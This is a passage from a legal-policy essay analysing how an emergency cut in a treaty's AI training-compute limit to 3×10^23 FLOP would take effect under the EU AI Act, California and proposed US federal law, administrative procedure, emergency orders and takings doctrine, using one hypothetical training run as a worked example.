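The European Union's AI Act comes closest to having an adjustable threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the capabilities that make it a systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a regulation that fills in or updates details of an EU law, but must first consult experts from the member states. The change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. It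 can take effect sooner if both declare that they have no objection.

If the treaty limit dropped to 3×10^23, the Commission could use its power to change the AI Act's threshold by delegated act. This would bring more models under the Act's duties, but the Commission couldn't ban them. Because the power exists to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, a developer could challenge a new figure that the Commission adopted only because a treaty body had chosen it. And unless Parliament and the Council both hurried, the emergency change would lapse about two months before the delegated act took effect.

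California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency about catastrophic risks, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds in international standards and recommend whether to update this definition. A treaty limit could therefore influence the recommendation, but only the legislature can change the number.

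The federal bills pending in December 2026 differ on who decides the threshold. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts at 10^26. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise that threshold by regulation but couldn't lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although those are usually a reason to lower a threshold. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule and would apply only to later obligations. The clause on changing the threshold doesn't mention international decisions. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), calls the official's rulemaking authority "narrow", which is fair. Trahan has since revised the bill.

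An earlier Senate bill left the decision to Congress. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which has to pass in the same way as a statute.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from three House members. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government AI testing office, require companies to adhere to limits on the growth of capabilities or "on inputs to the development of frontier models", which plainly include computation. If the bill passed, the center could probably adopt a treaty body's limit even if the statute never mentioned the treaty, much as a federal agency followed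 the international court's sea boundary with Canada. Most of the bill's measures wouldn't apply for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is too late to stop a training run. *The strongest AI bills yet* doesn't mention a link to an international decision in any of the three bills.

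The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a middle course, in which Congress writes a general definition into the statute and an agency issues a more precise one that it can update. This would suit a treaty threshold as long as Congress let the agency lower the number as well as raise it, and didn't make it wait 180 days.

### One training run under four laws

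Suppose the United States has ratified MIRI's draft. On day 0 the Director-General makes an emergency change that lowers the ceiling from 10^24 FLOP to 3×10^23. An American company is partway through a 5×10^23 FLOP training run that inspectors approved before it began. The run has used 2×10^23 FLOP and adds 10^22 a day. It will pass the new limit on day 10 and finish on day 30, when the emergency change is due to lapse.

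This is not a very large project. By MIRI's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so 112 could do it in a day. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the company might need about 225, which would have cost around $7 million in 2025.

This section also assumes that any statute Congress has passed allows prison for knowing violations and fines of up to $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives that figure for fines, citing a federal discussion draft of June 2026.

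| Domestic law | First day the company must obey 3×10^23 | Who can sue | Likely objection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text alone | Never, under MIRI's wording | Nobody with much chance of success | Article IV is a promise between governments | None |
| Statute with a floating reference | Day 0 on paper, but safely only after the company has notice | The government, to stop the run; the company, to block the limit | A foreign official made American law, without warning | Fines and possibly prison |
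| Statute obliging an agency to issue a rule | Day 5 at best, day 35 after the usual wait, day 65 for a major rule, around a year with public comment | The company, against the rule; others, to force the agency to act | The agency skipped required steps, or merely copied a foreign decision | The same, once the rule is in effect |
| Statute with a fixed limit of 10^24 | The day a new statute takes effect | Nobody has a claim against a run of 5×10^23 | No constitutional objection, but the country breaches the treaty | None below 10^24 |

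If the treaty is the only law in place, the company can finish its model. Article IV fails the test for self-execution in *Medellín* about as clearly as the promise to obey the international court did. Better wording might let the government ask a judge to stop the run from day 0, but prosecutors would still need a statute. China could raise the matter with the United States under the treaty's dispute procedure, which requires an acknowledgment within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. Both deadlines would pass before the company reached the new limit on day 10, so the US government might have to explain on day 5 why it could not stop the company from crossing it.

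Congress might have used a floating reference, making it illegal to exceed "the Strict Threshold as changed under Article III". The government could then go to court on day 0 and get an order before day 10. The company would answer that one international official, whom the United States could neither instruct nor dismiss without China's agreement, had changed the definition of a federal crime. This objection is stronger than Alaska's in the ship-fuel case, because there the Secretary of State could have refused the new rule.

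The government could point to the short duration and to *Touby*, in which the Supreme Court upheld temporary drug bans. But in that case an American Attorney General made the findings, and the statute listed what he had to consider. "Security risk" alone gives the Director-General little guidance, so Congress would need to add more to the statute. For example, it could recognize an emergency change only if the technical body had published test results showing dangerous capabilities in models below the old limit. This wouldn't require a new procedure, because Article XIII of the draft already lets the technical body run such tests and publish the results.

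A fixed limit avoids these arguments, but only Congress can change it. Congress can move fast, and in March 1933 it passed an emergency banking law in a single day. But a drafter who relies on that speed is assuming that most members will already agree when the evidence is new and perhaps secret.

### Why an ordinary rule would arrive too late

A statute that obliges an agency to issue a rule is somewhat easier to defend in court than a floating reference, because an American official takes the last formal step. It also takes longer to have effect, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires the agency to publish a proposal, take comments and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. EPA took nine to twelve months to go from proposal to final rule for its Montreal Protocol adjustments.

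If the agency skips the comment period and publishes a final rule on day 5, but observes the 30-day wait, the rule takes effect on day 35. By then the company will have finished its model, and the emergency change will have lapsed unless the Council has approved it.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 can double the wait. An agency must send every rule to Congress before it takes effect, and a major rule must usually wait 60 days after Congress receives it or the agency publishes it, whichever is later. A rule is major if the White House's regulatory office expects it to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year or to have certain other effects, such as significant harm to competition, investment or innovation. Our example company is too small to reach $100 million alone, but the rule would cover every developer training models with between 3×10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, so it could still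 be major. If it is, and the agency publishes it on day 5, it would take effect on day 65.

Both statutes contain exceptions that could bring the date forward to day 5:

- An agency can skip both the comments and the 30-day wait if it has good cause, such as an emergency that makes them impracticable. It must explain its reasons in the rule.
- The Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements don't apply to the extent that a rule involves a "foreign affairs function" of the United States.
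- A major rule can take effect sooner if the agency finds good cause for skipping public comment, or if the President determines by executive order that it is necessary for national security or because of an imminent threat to health or safety.

Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, but they have accepted it for security threats. After the September 11 attacks, the government skipped public comment when it issued rules for revoking the licenses of pilots it considered dangerous. The D.C. Circuit upheld those rules in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004). An agency would have a good chance of winning if it could show why a run above 3×10^23 was dangerous. Its case would be weaker if it cited only the treaty's thirty-day deadline, because the company could answer that the government had known about the deadline since ratification and should have prepared for it.

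The foreign affairs exception may not hold up in court, although it seems to fit this situation well. The Federal Circuit applied it in 1985 to limits on textile imports that were tied to trade negotiations. In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit wrote that an agency can use the exception only if ordinary rulemaking would threaten "definitely undesirable international consequences." The government could cite a treaty breach within days and the risk of a Chinese response. The company would reply that the rule regulates an American firm's use of its own computers in an American building, and that agencies could skip public comment on almost any rule if a treaty on the subject were enough. Even if the government won, it would still need good cause or the President's order to avoid the separate 60-day delay for major rules.

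Congress can avoid the dispute by writing the exemption into the AI statute, as it did in 2018 for most export-control rules. Alternatively, soon after ratification, the agency could take public comments on a general rule that explained how to count operations, which runs an emergency limit would cover and how the agency would notify companies. On day 0 it would then only need to issue a notice stating the number. A court might still treat that notice as a rule, but the agency would have a much better argument that another round of comments was unnecessary.

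The drug law is of limited use as a model because its temporary orders require 30 days' notice. The earliest possible order would take effect just as the emergency limit was due to lapse.

Congress could also reject the rule afterward. Under the Congressional Review Act, a joint resolution cancels a rule and prevents the agency from issuing another in substantially the same form without a new statute. A President whose delegate had supported the limit would probably veto such a resolution, but a new President might sign one. The agency could then be unable to follow later decisions that set a similar limit.

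### Stopping one run by order

A quicker approach is to order the company to stop. The Administrative Procedure Act's waiting periods apply to rules, and an order addressed to one company about one run generally isn't a rule. If Congress had authorized such orders, an official could sign one on day 1.

The Constitution usually entitles a company to a hearing before the government stops its business, but the Supreme Court allows a later hearing in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a statute that let federal inspectors close a mine immediately if it endangered public health or safety. The owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A statute on AI training could follow the same timetable. If the order came on day 1 and the company got its answer by day 6, a judge would have four days to hear an urgent request before the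 run reached the new limit.

The SAFE bill's halting power seems to point in this direction. A halting order is easiest to justify when the official finds that the particular run is dangerous. If the only reason is that an international body has lowered the limit, the company can argue that the government used an order to avoid making a rule. Congress could address this by requiring a permit for every run above 10^22 FLOP, with each permit allowing training only up to the current limit. The order would then enforce a condition that the company had accepted before the run began.

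MIRI's draft already requires advance approval at that level, but in a form that would cause legal problems in an American court. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve each run in writing at the training site, so a Chinese official could stop an American company from training a model in Ohio, below the treaty's own ceiling, without giving a reason. A general limit at least treats competitors alike, whereas deciding individual cases looks much more like the work of an American officer, which raises the Appointments Clause objection again. Congress could require an American official to make the domestic decision after hearing from both inspectors, though approving a run that China had refused would violate the treaty.

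### Notice and unfinished runs

A company must have a fair chance to learn what the law requires. Under the treaty on endangered species, changes take effect 90 days after the vote. A floating reference to MIRI's emergency clause would allow no such delay, so a new limit might bind a company before the company knew about it.

The solution is fairly simple because governments would know whom to notify. The draft requires a report before every run above 10^22 FLOP, and the report must include the training code, the data and the estimated total computation. The Commerce Department would then have a list of the companies that a lower limit could affect. Congress could make the new limit binding on a company 24 hours after the department serves notice on it. Publication in the Federal Register would serve as notice to everyone else. Limiting criminal penalties to people who knew about the change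 would remove most of the remaining unfairness.

Publication is worth insisting on because the executive branch has already tried to manage AI without it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto federal licensing system for AI models that operated under an unpublished framework, which left it unclear which models were covered. A company might tolerate that in a negotiation with the government, but a prosecutor would have great difficulty getting a conviction under a limit that the defendant could not have read.

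Runs already under way need their own rule, which Article IV's general duty to halt runs above a threshold doesn't provide. When the change is announced, the example company has used 2×10^23 FLOP and plans to use 5×10^23. Some officials might say the run already violates the new limit because of its planned size, while others might wait until day 10. Under the second reading, the company could train for ten more days and avoid a violation by stopping at 3×10^23.

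A second company might already have used 4×10^23 FLOP by day 0. The Constitution forbids punishing it for training it did while the higher limit applied, but the government can still forbid it to continue. A statute should therefore prohibit further training beyond the current limit, without making it an offense to have begun a training run or reached a certain size. Such a ban isn't retroactive punishment because it applies only to future conduct, even though it spoils plans that were lawful when the company made them.

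Congress could instead let existing runs finish. That would be fairer to companies that relied on their approval, and it may be sensible for routine changes announced months ahead. In an emergency, it could defeat the purpose of lowering the limit, because the run that alarmed the Director-General might already be in progress. Letting runs finish would also encourage companies to start large runs early whenever they expected the limit to fall.

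### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The company could sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, but it would probably lose.

A limit on training restricts how the owner may use its chips but lets it keep them. To decide whether a regulation of this kind is a taking, courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested and the character of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking. A pause of a few weeks is much shorter, and a developer can save a partly trained model and continue later. If the company stops on day 10 and the limit lapses on day 30, it loses 20 days of its chips' useful life, worth about $100,000 if the chips last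 four years. It may also lose staff time, customers and an advantage over foreign competitors.

The company's claim is stronger if the Council makes the limit permanent, because the company may never be able to finish the model. But the company can keep using what it has trained so far, and MIRI's draft lets it use the chips for other approved work. The Court's Prohibition cases also favor the government. A 1919 law banned beer with more than half a percent of alcohol as soon as it passed, and a brewer with a large stock of stronger beer sued. In *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), a divided Court held that the government didn't have to compensate him for the beer's lost value. The case is relevant because it also involved a numerical limit that changed overnight, but it isn't decisive, because courts have become more protective of property since then.

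The wording of the company's permit would also affect the outcome. Its claim that it had reasonable expectations would be stronger if the permit promised that it could complete 5×10^23 FLOP, and very weak if the permit warned that the limit could fall at any time.

The draft requires countries to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, and smaller owners might have to hand over their hardware to a larger data center. If the government takes physical possession of the chips, it normally has to pay for them. Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes that the United States might use its power to buy private property compulsorily. This cost comes from consolidating the chips, so it would arise even if the threshold never changed.

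### What the American veto changes

The American veto on the Council is the best answer to the charge that foreigners would be making American law, because no lower limit could last beyond thirty days without the consent of the President's delegate. But the veto doesn't help during the first thirty days unless the United States can cancel an emergency change immediately, so the treaty should state plainly that it can. Even then, a court might hesitate to treat a delegate's silence as an American decision. Congress would therefore be wise to require an American official's signature before the limit binds any company, which an official can provide within a day if the agency has prepared.

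The same veto strengthens the objection that a floating reference lets the President bypass Congress. The American and Chinese delegates could agree on a number and change the limit for every company in the United States without a vote in either house. A President who couldn't get Congress to restrict AI training could try to do it through an agreement with China. In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court refused to let a President give domestic force to a non-self-executing treaty on his own. Here a statute would support him, which makes his position much stronger, but the more control he has over the Council, the more the statute looks like a delegation to him. Under *Consumers' Research*, a court would ask whether Congress had given enough guidance on how to use the power.

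The President could also use this power to loosen the limit. If Congress banned runs above "the current threshold" and the Council raised the threshold from 10^24 to 10^26, the President and the Council would have legalized most of what Congress had meant to forbid. The Clean Air Act largely avoids this problem by following the Montreal Protocol only when it becomes stricter. The FRONTIER Act's July text does the reverse, allowing its regulator to raise the threshold but not lower it. A statute carrying out MIRI's agreement would need to adopt reductions automatically or by rule and leave increases to Congress.

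Congress could narrow the remaining discretion by letting the limit move only between, say, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and by requiring the President to give it written reasons whenever his delegate approves or blocks a change. That range would allow the example limit of 3×10^23 and, if training kept getting three times more efficient each year, another cut to 10^23 a year later. The cut after that would need a new statute. Members of Congress would then have to vote on the limit about every two years, which would keep them responsible for it while giving the government time to prepare them for each vote.

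China could impose a lower limit on its companies through an administrative order or quota without comparable litigation, so the delay would mostly fall on the American side. A change to the thresholds would also bind the other parties, which would have no seat on the Council unless the United States and China agreed to add them. These two founders could also amend the treaty without the others' consent. A German company might therefore have to stop a training run because of a decision its government had no power to block. Germany's constitutional court accepted the EU–Canada trade committee largely because it believed Germany could refuse the committee's decisions. Under MIRI's draft, Germany could refuse a decision only by withdrawing from the treaty on twelve months' notice, and it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips before it left.
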